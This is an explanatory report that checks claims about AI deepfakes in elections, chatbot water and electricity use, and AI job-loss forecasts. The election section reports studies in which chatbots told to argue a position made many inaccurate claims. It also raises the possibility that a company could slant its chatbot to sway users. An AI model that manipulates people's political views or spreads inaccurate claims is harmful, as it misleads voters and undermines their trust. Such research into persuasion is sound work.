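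Simon and Altay argue that if AI had swayed large numbers of voters, there would have been signs such as gaps between polls and results. They conclude that the evidence rules out strong effects but not subtle ones. In a close race, a shift of half a percentage point could decide the result without standing out from ordinary polling error. In Slovakia, a fake recording that seemed to catch the pro-European candidate discussing electoral fraud spread two days before the 2023 vote, and the pro-Russian candidate won. Researchers who studied the case think distrust of institutions and existing sympathy for Russia explain the result better than the recording does. Their explanation is plausible, but no one can observe how the vote would have gone without the recording.

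### Why cheap fakes moved few votes

To change an election result, a deepfake must reach people who might vote differently and persuade them. Simon and Altay assume for the sake of argument that people will use AI only to produce misinformation, then explain why both steps usually fail.

Political persuasion is difficult with any tool. A 2017 review of 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections estimated their average effect on people's choice of candidate at zero, and nine new experiments by the same researchers produced the same result. In a later trial, researchers showed more than 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months and found minimal effects. A single fake video is therefore unlikely to have much effect.

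Misinformation also tends to reach people who already agree with it. Most people see little of it, while a small group with strong views seeks it out. A clip that makes a politician look corrupt will therefore circulate mainly among voters who already dislike that politician. These viewers don't demand high quality. In India, someone made the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi appear to predict his opponent's victory just by cutting the word "not" from a video. The News Literacy Project found that such "cheap fakes", made without AI, were seven times as common as AI fakes in the American campaign.

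The remaining obstacle is distribution. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that each deceptive item in their sample would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI. If a campaign spends $300 producing a fake video and $30,000 getting people to watch it, using AI to cut the production cost to $1 saves about 1 per cent of its budget. The campaign still has to compete with other advertisements, news stories and family photographs for voters' attention.

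*Generative Propaganda* (2025) disputes this emphasis on quality, cost and distribution. It found that influencers, political consultants and other creators made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote someone, because they wanted to avoid lawsuits and damage to their reputations. Better software will change little if the main constraint is the cost of reaching voters, but if campaigns are mainly afraid of being caught, deceptive deepfakes could become common as soon as that fear fades, even without better technology.

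### Harms that did not show up in the results

The elections may have stayed calm partly because of the warnings, which would make this a case of the prevention paradox. Simon and Altay think the fears were exaggerated but accept that they may have been beneficial. Late in the American campaign, Google and OpenAI stopped their chatbots from answering questions about the election. The low shares of AI content in India and Bangladesh suggest that American rules and penalties were not the main reason so little appeared, but they cannot show how much difference AI companies' worldwide restrictions made.

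In the best-known incident, voters received phone calls before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024 in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote. A New Orleans street magician made the recording in 20 minutes for $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, and the Federal Communications Commission fined the political consultant responsible $6 million. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the consultant could have hired an impersonator and that the effect on turnout is unclear. Still, a warning that somebody would use a cloned voice to try to keep people from voting would have been correct. PolitiFact thought the incident stood out partly because nobody repeated it.

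Deepfakes also caused harm that had little to do with who won. Stockwell reported that some British voters could not tell whether election material was authentic. People also made deepfake pornography of female politicians, several of whom said it left them distressed. Stockwell warned that more of it might discourage women from standing. The researcher Daniel Schiff told PolitiFact that deepfakes seemed quite effective at stirring up hostility between parties. None of this would show up in a count of changed votes, so a critic who cites the 2024 results to dismiss all concern about political deepfakes understates the risk.

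### Chatbots that argue

A year after the American election, two large studies complicated the claim that political persuasion barely works. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Science, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 language models. They told the models to argue for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group whose conversations involved no persuasion.

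The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and raised agreement by about 9 points. With the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, the estimated effect was 16 points, or 26 among people who had disagreed at the start. For two OpenAI models, a conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, so the old research on advertisements may be a poor guide to how persuasive chatbots can be.

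Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people had feared would make the models persuasive, added less than half a point. Asking the model for facts and evidence worked better than asking it to tell stories or appeal to the listener's morals. About 30 per cent of the models' claims were inaccurate under the most persuasive conditions, compared with 16 per cent on average. The errors may have been a by-product of making so many claims, since telling one model to invent information did not make it significantly more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, an author of both studies, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

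The other study, *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, appeared in Nature the same week and dealt with candidates rather than issues. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates around the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The conversations changed people's candidate preferences more than video advertisements usually do in studies. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), and voters might react differently in a real campaign.

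Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then tested AI against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They let the debaters choose the issues, paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent of those who talked with the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked with the various groups of human persuaders.

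Speed seems to explain most of the AI's advantage. The AI wrote replies of almost 300 words in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters they had coached. Listeners were also poor at noticing false claims. They were about as likely to think a persuader had made things up when few of the persuader's claims were inaccurate as when many were.

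Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A campaign would therefore have to talk to voters shortly before they voted, or keep talking to them. A shift in average agreement also doesn't measure how many people would change their vote, since every listener could move two points on a hundred-point scale without anyone voting differently.

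These experiments support a different warning from the one people gave about 2024. A persuasive chatbot gives reasons, many of them true, to someone who keeps reading, whereas a deepfake misleads people about an event and most viewers see it for a few seconds. The experiments weaken Simon and Altay's argument that persuasion is hard, but not their argument about distribution. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants and doubt that many people would choose to have long political discussions with an AI. However, participants needed to complete only two exchanges to be paid, and they completed seven on average.

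Companies that already have an audience can get people's attention more easily. Hundreds of millions of people talk with general-purpose chatbots every week, and some of them ask about politics, so a company could try to influence them by slanting its own chatbot. Counting deepfakes would not reveal such an attempt. Simon and Altay think it would probably come to light and provoke a backlash, though they can't rule out that a company would try.

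### The 2026 midterms

The warnings returned before the US midterm elections of November 2026. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats to the 2026 Midterms* (2026) noted that 2024 was supposed to be the "first AI election" and argued that the threat was growing. Conditions had changed in several ways since 2024, so that year's calm was not a safe basis for predicting another quiet year.

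Campaigns seemed less afraid of using deepfakes. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, used a deepfake from the Texas contest between Ken Paxton and James Talarico to illustrate the risk from AI campaign advertisements. By October, Solender (2026), in *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true*, was describing attack advertisements whose images included defaced Bibles and a board game with a "Death to America" card. *Generative Propaganda* would lead us to expect roughly this if the threat to a campaign's reputation had weakened. CETaS had already reported in November 2025 that some political parties were making the misuse of AI worse, and that people had used AI in that year's elections to try to reduce turnout.

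Official defences were also weaker. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*, reported that the federal government was cooperating less with states and technology companies. If safeguards helped prevent disruption in 2024, their decline should have led to more of it in 2026, so researchers can test the idea by comparing the two elections.

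One foreign operation got around the problem of distribution by using existing news outlets. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write almost 100 fabricated news stories, which they tried to place in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Some legitimate outlets published them before OpenAI stopped the operation. Simon and Altay had argued that AI can do little to make a source seem trustworthy, but the operatives relied on the trust that readers already had in those outlets. We don't know how many people read or believed the stories.

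Misinformation can also harm election officials, whether or not it changes votes. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, Larry Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice, an American legal institute, told Hendrix (2026) that officials increasingly face threats of violence because of misinformation, some of it connected to AI.

None of this shows that AI changed a result in November. The reports above date from before the vote, and most of them describe what campaigns and foreign governments produced rather than how voters responded. As of early December 2026, there does not seem to be a count of AI content in the midterms comparable to those for 2024, some of which took more than half a year to appear. It is too early to call 2026 either the year deepfakes swung an election or a second false alarm.

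Public fear of deepfakes is easier to document than their effects on voting. In a survey of eight countries, 84 per cent of people were concerned about AI being used to create fake content. In a study of the 2024 election, about four in five Americans were at least somewhat worried about AI and election misinformation. People who followed more news about AI worried more. The coverage may have caused the worry, but worried people may also seek out the coverage.

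### What the alarm cost

People who believe that AI is corrupting elections may lose confidence in a result that nobody corrupted. Political communication researchers Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch examined this danger in a 2024 experiment on warnings about disinformation. Simon and Altay cite the experiment in arguing that exaggerated talk about AI and elections could reduce trust in democratic institutions and satisfaction with democracy. In Stockwell's *Lessons learned* (2025), Alexander Babuta of the Turing Institute argues that fear of interference can damage democracy as much as misleading content does. He could be right if the content does very little damage, but Simon and Altay expect the damage from alarm to be small too, compared with the other causes of a decades-long decline in trust.

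Alarming coverage usually presents misinformation as a social media problem. One study found that such coverage lowered people's trust in news on social media but raised their trust in printed news, which might be a benefit. However, an analysis covering 40 countries and more than 194,000 participants found that people are good at recognising false news but too sceptical of true news. A warning that only encourages doubt could therefore make their judgement worse.

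General doubt about recordings helps anyone caught on camera to dismiss real footage as fake. The benefit a public figure gains when some people believe such a denial is known as the liar's dividend. Suppose politicians deny every damaging recording, real or not. Voters then learn nothing from a denial and have to rely on how common they think fakes are. A voter who thinks one damaging recording in twenty is fake will probably believe a given recording, but a voter who has read that fakes are everywhere and thinks half are fake may give a guilty politician the benefit of the doubt.

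There is limited evidence that this works outside such an example. Simon and Altay cite a 2023 study by Schiff and colleagues as a sign that the tactic can help politicians, but they doubt that AI adds much to plain lying, since supporters often accept a denial whatever the evidence. Journalists can also check footage against witnesses' accounts and pictures taken from other angles. Voters who ask a chatbot to check it will do less well. Ahmed reports that in Brennan Center tests between February and August 2026, popular chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most could not identify AI-made images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves.

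During the 2024 British election, social media users wrongly decided that Mark Matlock, a Reform UK candidate, did not exist, because his profile picture looked AI-edited. The rumour led to online abuse against him. Stockwell blames persistent exaggeration about AI and elections for creating an atmosphere in which such theories thrive.

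## Claims about the water and electricity used by a chatbot

Disputes about how much electricity and water a chatbot uses should be easier to settle than disputes about whether a fake recording changed an election. A company can meter what its chatbot uses, while nobody can observe how the election would have gone without the recording. But few companies publish these figures. Bahi (2026) found in *TokWatt*, a database of 134 published estimates, that figures for a single chatbot answer differed by a factor of about 100, mostly because researchers had counted different equipment and different kinds of task.

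### From one estimate to a slogan

In September 2024 the Washington Post reported that ChatGPT, running GPT-4, used 519 millilitres of water to write a 100-word email, slightly more than a standard bottle. Shaolei Ren, an engineer at the University of California, Riverside, made the estimate for an average American data centre. His group had earlier estimated that GPT-3 used a bottle for every 10 to 50 answers.

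Ren's method multiplies the electricity an answer needs by the water used per unit of electricity, both to cool the data centre and to generate the power. The independent writer Andy Masley traced the inputs in *I might have found the specific way*. The Post assumed 140 watt-hours (Wh) per email, enough to run a 10-watt bulb for 14 hours. Ren's averages for the United States were about 0.55 litres of water per kilowatt-hour for cooling and 3.14 litres at the power station. By these figures, the email needed about 77 ml at the data centre and 440 ml at the power station. Roughly half of the power-station water evaporates from reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams, and Masley argues that most of this would evaporate whether or not anyone used the chatbot.

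The water rates had hardly changed since the GPT-3 study, which assumed about 4 Wh per answer, so the new electricity figure of 140 Wh explains almost all of the increase. Ren told Sentient, for *Everyone’s Talking About ChatGPT’s Water Use*, that he took the figure from the mid-2024 version of EcoLogits, a project that estimates AI's use of resources. Masley suspects that Ren instead scaled up a smaller model's consumption to GPT-4's rumoured size, and quotes a podcast in which Ren described doing something similar. Ren's account deserves more weight, but the figure was doubtful either way. A server running GPT-4 drew about 10 kilowatts, so an answer that used 140 Wh would have needed the whole server for 50 seconds, but such servers answer many people at once, within a few seconds each.

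Lower estimates already existed. In *WaPo is very wrong on ChatGPT energy use*, the blogger hauntsaninja pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-3 paper implied 0.8 Wh for an email of that length, 1/175 of the Post's figure. That figure therefore looks exaggerated even on the evidence available in 2024, although OpenAI had published no GPT-4 data that would have corrected it.

As other outlets repeated the number, they dropped the conditions attached to it. In *Sending One Email With ChatGPT is the Equivalent of Consuming One Bottle*, Crouse (2024) named GPT-4 in the article but not in the headline. Crouse also passed on the Post's calculation that if 16 million Americans each wrote one such email a week, the emails would use as much water in a year as Rhode Island uses in a day and a half. That comparison might have reassured readers, but the bottle was easier to remember. Fortune repeated the 519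 ml, as did ECOticias' *A 100-word email written with ChatGPT may use about 17.6 fluid ounces* (2026) as late as June 2026.

By then a larger figure was circulating. In eWeek's *Sam Altman Calls AI Water Usage Claims ‘Totally Insane’*, OpenAI's chief executive complained that people online were claiming "17 gallons of water for each query". That is about 124 times the Post's figure of 519 ml, which is roughly 17.6 American fluid ounces, so someone may have mistaken ounces for gallons.

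Ren defends the 2024 estimate as the best possible at the time, but told Sentient that people should not use it to describe "today's optimized systems". EcoLogits now gives about 6 ml of water for an email.

### What later estimates found

Google metered the machines that run its Gemini chatbot and published the results in August 2025 in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 Wh of electricity and 0.26 ml of water, about five drops. The AI chips used 0.14 Wh. The rest of the electricity went to other parts of the servers, machines kept idle in reserve, and overheads such as cooling.

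Google counted only the water that cools its data centres, while most of the water in the Post's bottle estimate was used by power stations. PC Gamer's *'They're just hiding the critical information'* reports that Ren objected to Google's comparison with his earlier work for this reason. His objection is fair. Adding power-station water at his American average would raise Google's figure to about 1 ml, which is four times what the company announced but still only about a five-hundredth of a bottle.

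Some of the gap reflects progress. Google says the electricity used by its median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, which implies about 8 Wh in May 2024. If GPT-4 used a similar amount, the Post's 140 Wh was about 18 times too high when it appeared. Masley estimates that it was 50 to 250 times too high. Both estimates are uncertain because OpenAI has not said how much electricity GPT-4 used.

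Estimates of electricity use have also fallen. In 2023 Alex de Vries estimated that a ChatGPT request used about 3 Wh. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?*, a 2025 analysis by an AI research group, revised this to 0.3 Wh. It attributed the difference to better models and hardware, and to the original estimate's assumption that answers were longer than they are. Global Footprint Network's *Digging Deeper* (2026) adds that de Vries was estimating how much power ChatGPT's infrastructure might draw, while the later researchers were estimating what a representative query uses on modern equipment. His figure may have been reasonable in 2023, but it is too high for a short answer today.

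*Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft researchers, estimated a median of 0.31 Wh per query. Altman gave 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query, without explaining how OpenAI calculated it. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all benefit from a low estimate, but Epoch AI, which doesn't sell a chatbot, reached nearly the same figure.

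### Long reasoning and agents

The figures above are for short answers. Some models write a long chain of hidden reasoning before they reply, and agents carry out a task by calling a model many times. Bahi's central values are 0.34 Wh for a short answer, 4.7 Wh for a reasoning answer and 150 Wh for a task given to a coding agent. Individual cases vary widely. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) cites 33.8 Wh for a long GPT-5 prompt that needed a lot of reasoning.

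In *The real energy use of agentic AI* (The Climate Brink, August 2026), the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analysed eight weeks of his own work with the coding agent Claude Code. He typed 1,138 prompts, which set off more than 14,000 calls to the model. About 96 per cent of the text processed was material the agent had already processed. Hausfather estimated that each prompt used about 150 Wh, about 600 times as much as a chat prompt. He compared counting prompts to measuring driving by the number of trips.

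He knew exactly how much text the models had processed but had to estimate the electricity needed to process it, so his estimate ranges from 60 to 290 Wh. He is also an unusually heavy user. Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, used similar logs and estimated about 41 Wh for a median session, which can include several prompts.

*Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) reports direct measurements of the electricity AI agents used in twelve attempts at engineering tasks on a local device. Each attempt used between 42 and 102 Wh, with a median of 79 Wh. These measurements weren't taken in a data centre, but they make tens of watt-hours per task believable.

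Hausfather's 150 Wh is close to the 140 Wh that the Post attributed to an email. At Ren's average water rates, using that much electricity would consume about 550 ml of water, including water at the power station. A bottle of water is therefore a reasonable rough estimate for a large coding task in 2026, though it was a bad one for a short email.

### Fifty prompts a day

For someone who sends 50 prompts a day, the total electricity use varies greatly with the estimate used. The table compares this total with the average American household's daily use, which is about 29,000 Wh according to Epoch AI's guide *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026).

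| Estimate | One prompt | Fifty prompts | Share of household electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Post, email, 2024 | 140 Wh | 7,000 Wh | 24% |
| De Vries, 2023 | 3 Wh | 150 Wh | 0.5% |
| Ostrovsky, including a share of model development | 0.6 Wh | 30 Wh | 0.1% |
| Google, median text prompt | 0.24 Wh | 12 Wh | 0.04% |
| Bahi, reasoning answer | 4.7 Wh | 235 Wh | 0.8% |
| Hausfather, agent prompt | 150 Wh | 7,500 Wh | 26% |

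Ordinary chat accounts for about a thousandth of the household's electricity, or less. If one of the 50 prompts starts a large agent task, the chatbot's electricity use for the day rises from about 17 Wh to 167 Wh (using Bahi's figures), and that task accounts for 90 per cent of it. Advice to send fewer prompts would not address most of this person's consumption.

Fifty emails would use 26 litres of water at the Post's rate, or 1.6 per cent of the 1,600 litres that Couch cites as an average American's daily use. They would use 0.3 litres (0.02 per cent) at EcoLogits' current rate and 13 ml (less than 0.001 per cent) at Google's, which covers only cooling.

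### The thousandfold error in *Empire of AI*

In *Empire of AI*, a 2025 book about OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao wrote that a data centre Google had proposed for Cerrillos, near Santiago in Chile, could need more than a thousand times as much water as the district's population. In November 2025, Masley argued in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use* that this figure was far too high. Hao sent him her source and asked a Chilean collaborator to check it with the local water utility.

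Hao (2025) published a correction that December. A government document had labelled the district's water use in litres when the figures were in cubic metres (1,000 litres each). Google stated in its filing that the data centre could use 169 litres a second, or 5.33 billion litres a year. The district's residents, who numbered about 88,000, had used 5.10 billion litres in 2019, not 5.10 million. The data centre could have used 1.045 times as much water as the residents.

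Dividing by the population would have exposed the mistake. The original figure works out at 0.16 litres per person a day, less than a glass of water for all drinking, cooking and washing. The corrected figure is 159 litres, and fifty emails at EcoLogits' rate would add about 0.2 per cent to that. Hao accepted that she should have made such a check and took full responsibility. The corrected sentence now reads that the data centre "could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos".

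Masley thinks even this is too high, because 169 litres a second was the most Google could draw. He puts the likely use at about 22 per cent of the city's. Hao kept the maximum because researchers don't agree on how much to deduct, and because companies can ask for more later. Amazon, for example, asked to raise the limit at three existing data centres in Aragon, Spain, by 48 per cent. Hao's wording is defensible, but readers would learn more from seeing both numbers.

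The corrected figure is still a serious demand on a region in long drought. Google halted the project in 2024 after a court ordered it to reconsider the effects of climate change on the aquifer, according to WIRED (2025). The residents had good reason to worry, and the exaggeration gave their opponents something easy to attack.

The mistake is still online despite the correction. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's undated page *AI wants our water* equates the 7.6 million litres a day it gives for the project with the community's use in a whole year. In the right units, the project's daily figure is about half of what the residents use in a day. Fast Company Middle East's *How much energy does agentic AI actually use?* made another thousandfold error by giving Hausfather's estimate as 150 kilowatt-hours per prompt. At that rate, one prompt would use as much electricity as an American household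 does in five days.

### What a small figure per prompt leaves out

Google's median can also mislead people, in the opposite direction. To calculate it, Elsworth and colleagues ranked Gemini's models by average electricity per prompt and took the average for the model that answered the middle prompt. They chose a median because a few very demanding prompts would distort the mean. A median is sensible for describing a typical user, but total consumption is the mean multiplied by the number of prompts, so the demanding prompts matter a great deal.

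Oviedo and colleagues estimate that a billion queries a day would need 0.7 gigawatt-hours of electricity, or 1.7 gigawatt-hours if one in ten were long reasoning queries, even though the electricity used by the median query would hardly change.

Google's figure also excludes training, outside networks, users' own devices and non-text prompts. Training the final version of xAI's Grok 4 used as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year, according to Ostrovsky, and companies use far more computing power on experiments than on final versions. A chat message still uses little energy when a share of development is included, as it is in Ostrovsky's 0.6 Wh estimate, but development adds to the total electricity that power companies have to supply.

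That total is growing quickly. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a 2026 report by the International Energy Agency, estimates that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, 17 per cent more than the year before. Consumption by AI-focused data centres rose 50 per cent. The agency expects data centres to use 950 TWh a year by 2030, about 3 per cent of the world's electricity. The research firm Gartner (2026), whose estimate for 2025 is lower, forecasts that data centres will use 565 TWh in 2026 and that AI servers will account for 31 per cent of this, about 175 TWh.

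Short chats can account for very little of this. The agency calculates that replacing every conventional internet search with a simple AI query would use less than 4 TWh a year. Agents could use much more electricity. Bahi calculates that if a billion people each delegated ten tasks a day to agents, on top of 20 short chats, together these would draw about 63 gigawatts, close to the average for all the world's data centres in 2026. This figure illustrates scale and is not a forecast, and it assumes no further gains in efficiency. A company can truthfully announce that each prompt uses less electricity while its total consumption goes up. Altman called total energy use, as opposed to use per query, a fair concern.

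### Water in a dry district

Water is a more local problem than carbon emissions, because a litre saved in a wet region doesn't help a dry one. The Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026) reports that two-thirds of new data centre construction since 2022 has been in areas already under high water stress. It puts American data centres' direct consumption at 17 to 19 billion gallons a year, and cites an estimate that generating their electricity consumed 211 billion gallons in 2023. Jonathan Koomey, who studies computing's energy use, told WIRED that this indirect use shouldn't count, since people don't usually count it for other industries.

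In California's Imperial Valley, the developer of what could become the state's largest AI data centre is suing the Imperial Irrigation District for 287 million gallons of Colorado River water a year, according to TechSpot's *California's largest AI data center is suing for access* (2026). The district had denied it water for cooling, and the developer hopes to combine the water rights of several plots of farmland, according to Fadilpasic's *The Largest Data Center In California Has Been Denied Water For Cooling* (2026).

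A site can use over a billion litres of water a year even if each prompt it answers uses only five drops. At Google's rate of 0.26 ml a prompt, that much water would cool about 11 billion prompts a day. The request equals only about 1.6 per cent of American data centres' direct water consumption and would barely show in a national total. Its effect on the valley depends on how much water those fields use now and who would go without if the data centre took it.

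Industry representatives understate this kind of risk when they respond to it with national comparisons. In November 2025 the heads of the AI Infrastructure Coalition, an industry group, called data centres' water use "minimal" and said it was less than that of America's golf courses. Such a comparison doesn't show whether a dry district has enough water. Altman said "we" no longer use evaporative cooling, which may be true of OpenAI, but the Water Foundation says the method is especially common in newer, larger data centres. Companies can cool with less water, but this usually takes more electricity.

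### What people believe, and what it costs

In a 2025 poll reported in EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, 72 per cent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about AI's environmental effects. There is less evidence about how much water and electricity they think a prompt uses. Verasight's *Most Americans don't realize ChatGPT conversations use water* (2023) asked 1,000 people whether they were aware that an average conversation needs about 16 ounces of water. Two-thirds said no and 10 per cent said yes. The question presented a rough estimate as fact, so the survey may have done more to spread the claim than to measure belief in it.

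*From Perception to Action* (2026) tested whether people know how much electricity chatbots use. Of 77 participants, most of them regular chatbot users, 95 per cent said they were at least somewhat aware of the amount, yet 88 per cent misjudged it, some guessing too high and others too low. The sample is small, but it suggests that the public doesn't only overestimate chatbots' energy use.

*Who Should Pay for AI's Water Bill?* (2026), a survey of 703 Americans by the calculator website Omni Calculator, found that nearly three in four said they would change how they used AI after learning about its water use. For someone who only chats with AI, this would save very little water. Producing a kilogram of beef takes 925 litres of water, according to Sentient, so skipping one 100-gram burger would save as much as giving up 50 AI-written emails a day for about ten months.

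Masley, in *Reactions to MIT Technology Review's report on AI and the environment*, argues that campaigners have limited time and energy and should spend them on larger sources of emissions. That is plausible, but worry about chatbots doesn't seem to have kept people from opposing data centres. In the first three months of 2026, local campaigns led to the cancellation of 20 proposed American projects worth $41 billion, according to the Water Foundation, and water use was a common concern in such campaigns.

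The wrong number may do more harm in those disputes. A resident who tells a planning hearing that every email uses a bottle of water gives the developer an easy rebuttal, and may leave less time to ask how much water the site would draw in August, when cooling needs are high and the river is low.

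## Forecasts that AI will eliminate jobs

Forecasts about jobs often come with a deadline, so people can check them later. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, would do better than radiologists within five years. A trainee doctor recalled in The New Republic that Hinton then added, "It might be 10 years." Ten years later, radiology is still a growing and very well-paid profession.

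### Radiology after ten years

Software soon became good at the task Hinton had in mind. Mousa writes in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that CheXNet, a 2017 model, could detect pneumonia in chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of certified radiologists. Yet in 2025 American training programmes in diagnostic radiology offered a record 1,208 posts, according to Slashdot's summary of Mousa's article. Vacancy rates were also at a record high, according to a passage quoted in the blog post *AI isn’t replacing radiologists* (2025). Average pay was $520,000, 48 per cent more than in 2015, or about 9 per cent more after inflation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), writing in Fortune, puts the 2025 average at $571,000.

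Part of the explanation is that the software worked less well in practice than in tests. Its accuracy could fall by up to 20 percentage points at hospitals that had not supplied training data. Radiologists also spend only 36 per cent of their time interpreting images, and most of the rest talking to patients, teaching and doing administrative work.

Radiologists' other tasks would not have protected everyone's job, however. If software took over all the image reading, 100 radiologists would have only enough work left for 64. For all of them to stay busy, the remaining work would have to grow by 56 per cent. If software halved the reading time, the remaining work would have to grow by 22 per cent. Only about half of American radiologists used AI, so the time saved was probably smaller still, and an ageing population needed more scans. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports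 that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects radiology employment to grow by 5 per cent from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3 per cent for all occupations.

The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience in 2016, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. Hinton had good reason to expect rapid progress in reading images, and neither of the two AI researchers on stage with him objected. But the advice to stop training radiologists also depended on how much of the job was image reading and how many scans patients would need. Hinton was an authority on neural networks and had no special knowledge of hospital staffing. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that he told the New York Times in 2025 he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, and now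 expects radiologists to work with AI.

If hospitals had followed his advice, the shortage would be worse. At the 2025 rate, each year without new trainees would have meant about 1,200 fewer future radiologists in the United States. The doctor writing in The New Republic knows "at least a few people" who chose other careers because of such predictions, but we can't tell from one doctor's acquaintances how many students did so. The record number of training posts doesn't show this either, because it measures how many places programmes offered, not how many students wanted them.

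By 2026 the debate had shifted to how to combine AI with radiologists. The Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz told Knowable Magazine that even where AI is more reliable on average, it makes some mistakes that a person would not. A radiologist who must check every AI decision may not save much time. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, nevertheless says that AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" now. Some hospital leaders blame regulation for the delay and point to good results in screening mammograms. The opinion article *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* argues, against Katz, that AI is not ready to replace radiologists on any meaningful scale. The failure of the 2016 forecast is only limited reassurance for students starting medical school today, because they will not practise radiology for about a decade.

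### What Amodei forecast

The best-known forecast whose deadline has not yet passed came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In May 2025 he told Axios, for *Behind the Curtain* (2025), that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20 per cent within one to five years, which means between May 2026 and May 2030. He was referring to jobs in fields such as technology, finance, law and consulting.

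The forecast in Axios gives the size of the harm and a deadline, but no probability. Axios used the word "could" and described 20 per cent unemployment alongside a cure for cancer as "one very possible scenario". The range of 10 to 20 per cent unemployment is also wide. In an American labour force of about 170 million, it would mean between 17 million and 34 million people out of work.

Amodei made two predictions, one about entry-level jobs and one about unemployment, and the first could come true without the second. Suppose law firms, banks and software companies halve their junior posts over five years by not replacing people who leave. If the graduates they would have hired find work in schools and hospitals, unemployment will barely change. Many of those graduates may still be worse off, earning less or doing work they didn't train for.

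Other outlets made the forecast sound more certain. SiliconANGLE's *AI set to eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years* (2025) kept "could" in the article but dropped it from the headline. Allwork.Space's *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Will Swiftly Decimate Entry-Level White-Collar Jobs* (2025) changed it to "will" and told readers that their fears were "absolutely correct". Tom's Hardware's headline, *Anthropic CEO says AI could cause up to 20% unemployment*, gave only the top of the range. The phrase "white-collar bloodbath" appeared in Axios's headline but in none of the remarks Axios quoted. These headlines exaggerated Amodei's forecast, but he had made that easier by also saying of workers, without hedging, "Most of them are unaware that this is about to happen".

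Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained*, traces how Amodei's position has shifted since then. In January 2026 Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he suggested that if AI did 90 per cent of a job, the remaining 10 per cent would expand to fill people's time, making them about ten times as productive. A month later he said lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology" and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income. The May 2025 forecast is still the one to check because it has numbers and a deadline.

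### Unemployment in late 2026

American unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, a year and a half after the forecast. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when they had been expected to add 90,000, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Unemployment still fell because the labour force shrank by about 178,000, according to Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026). The official rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, so it can understate how hard jobs are to find.

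The labour force shrank by a million over the year, but that is too few people to hide unemployment on the scale Amodei described. Counting all of them as unemployed would still put the rate at only about 4.6 per cent. Some economists read the November figures as a sign of too few workers, and Rainey credits investment in AI with helping manufacturers add 13,000 jobs.

For the lower end of the forecast to come true, about 10 million more people would have to be out of work by May 2030. American unemployment has risen quickly before, doubling from 5 to 10 per cent between the end of 2007 and October 2009 during a financial crisis. The current rate shows that the faster versions of Amodei's forecast were wrong, but it doesn't rule out the slower ones.

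### Young workers in exposed occupations

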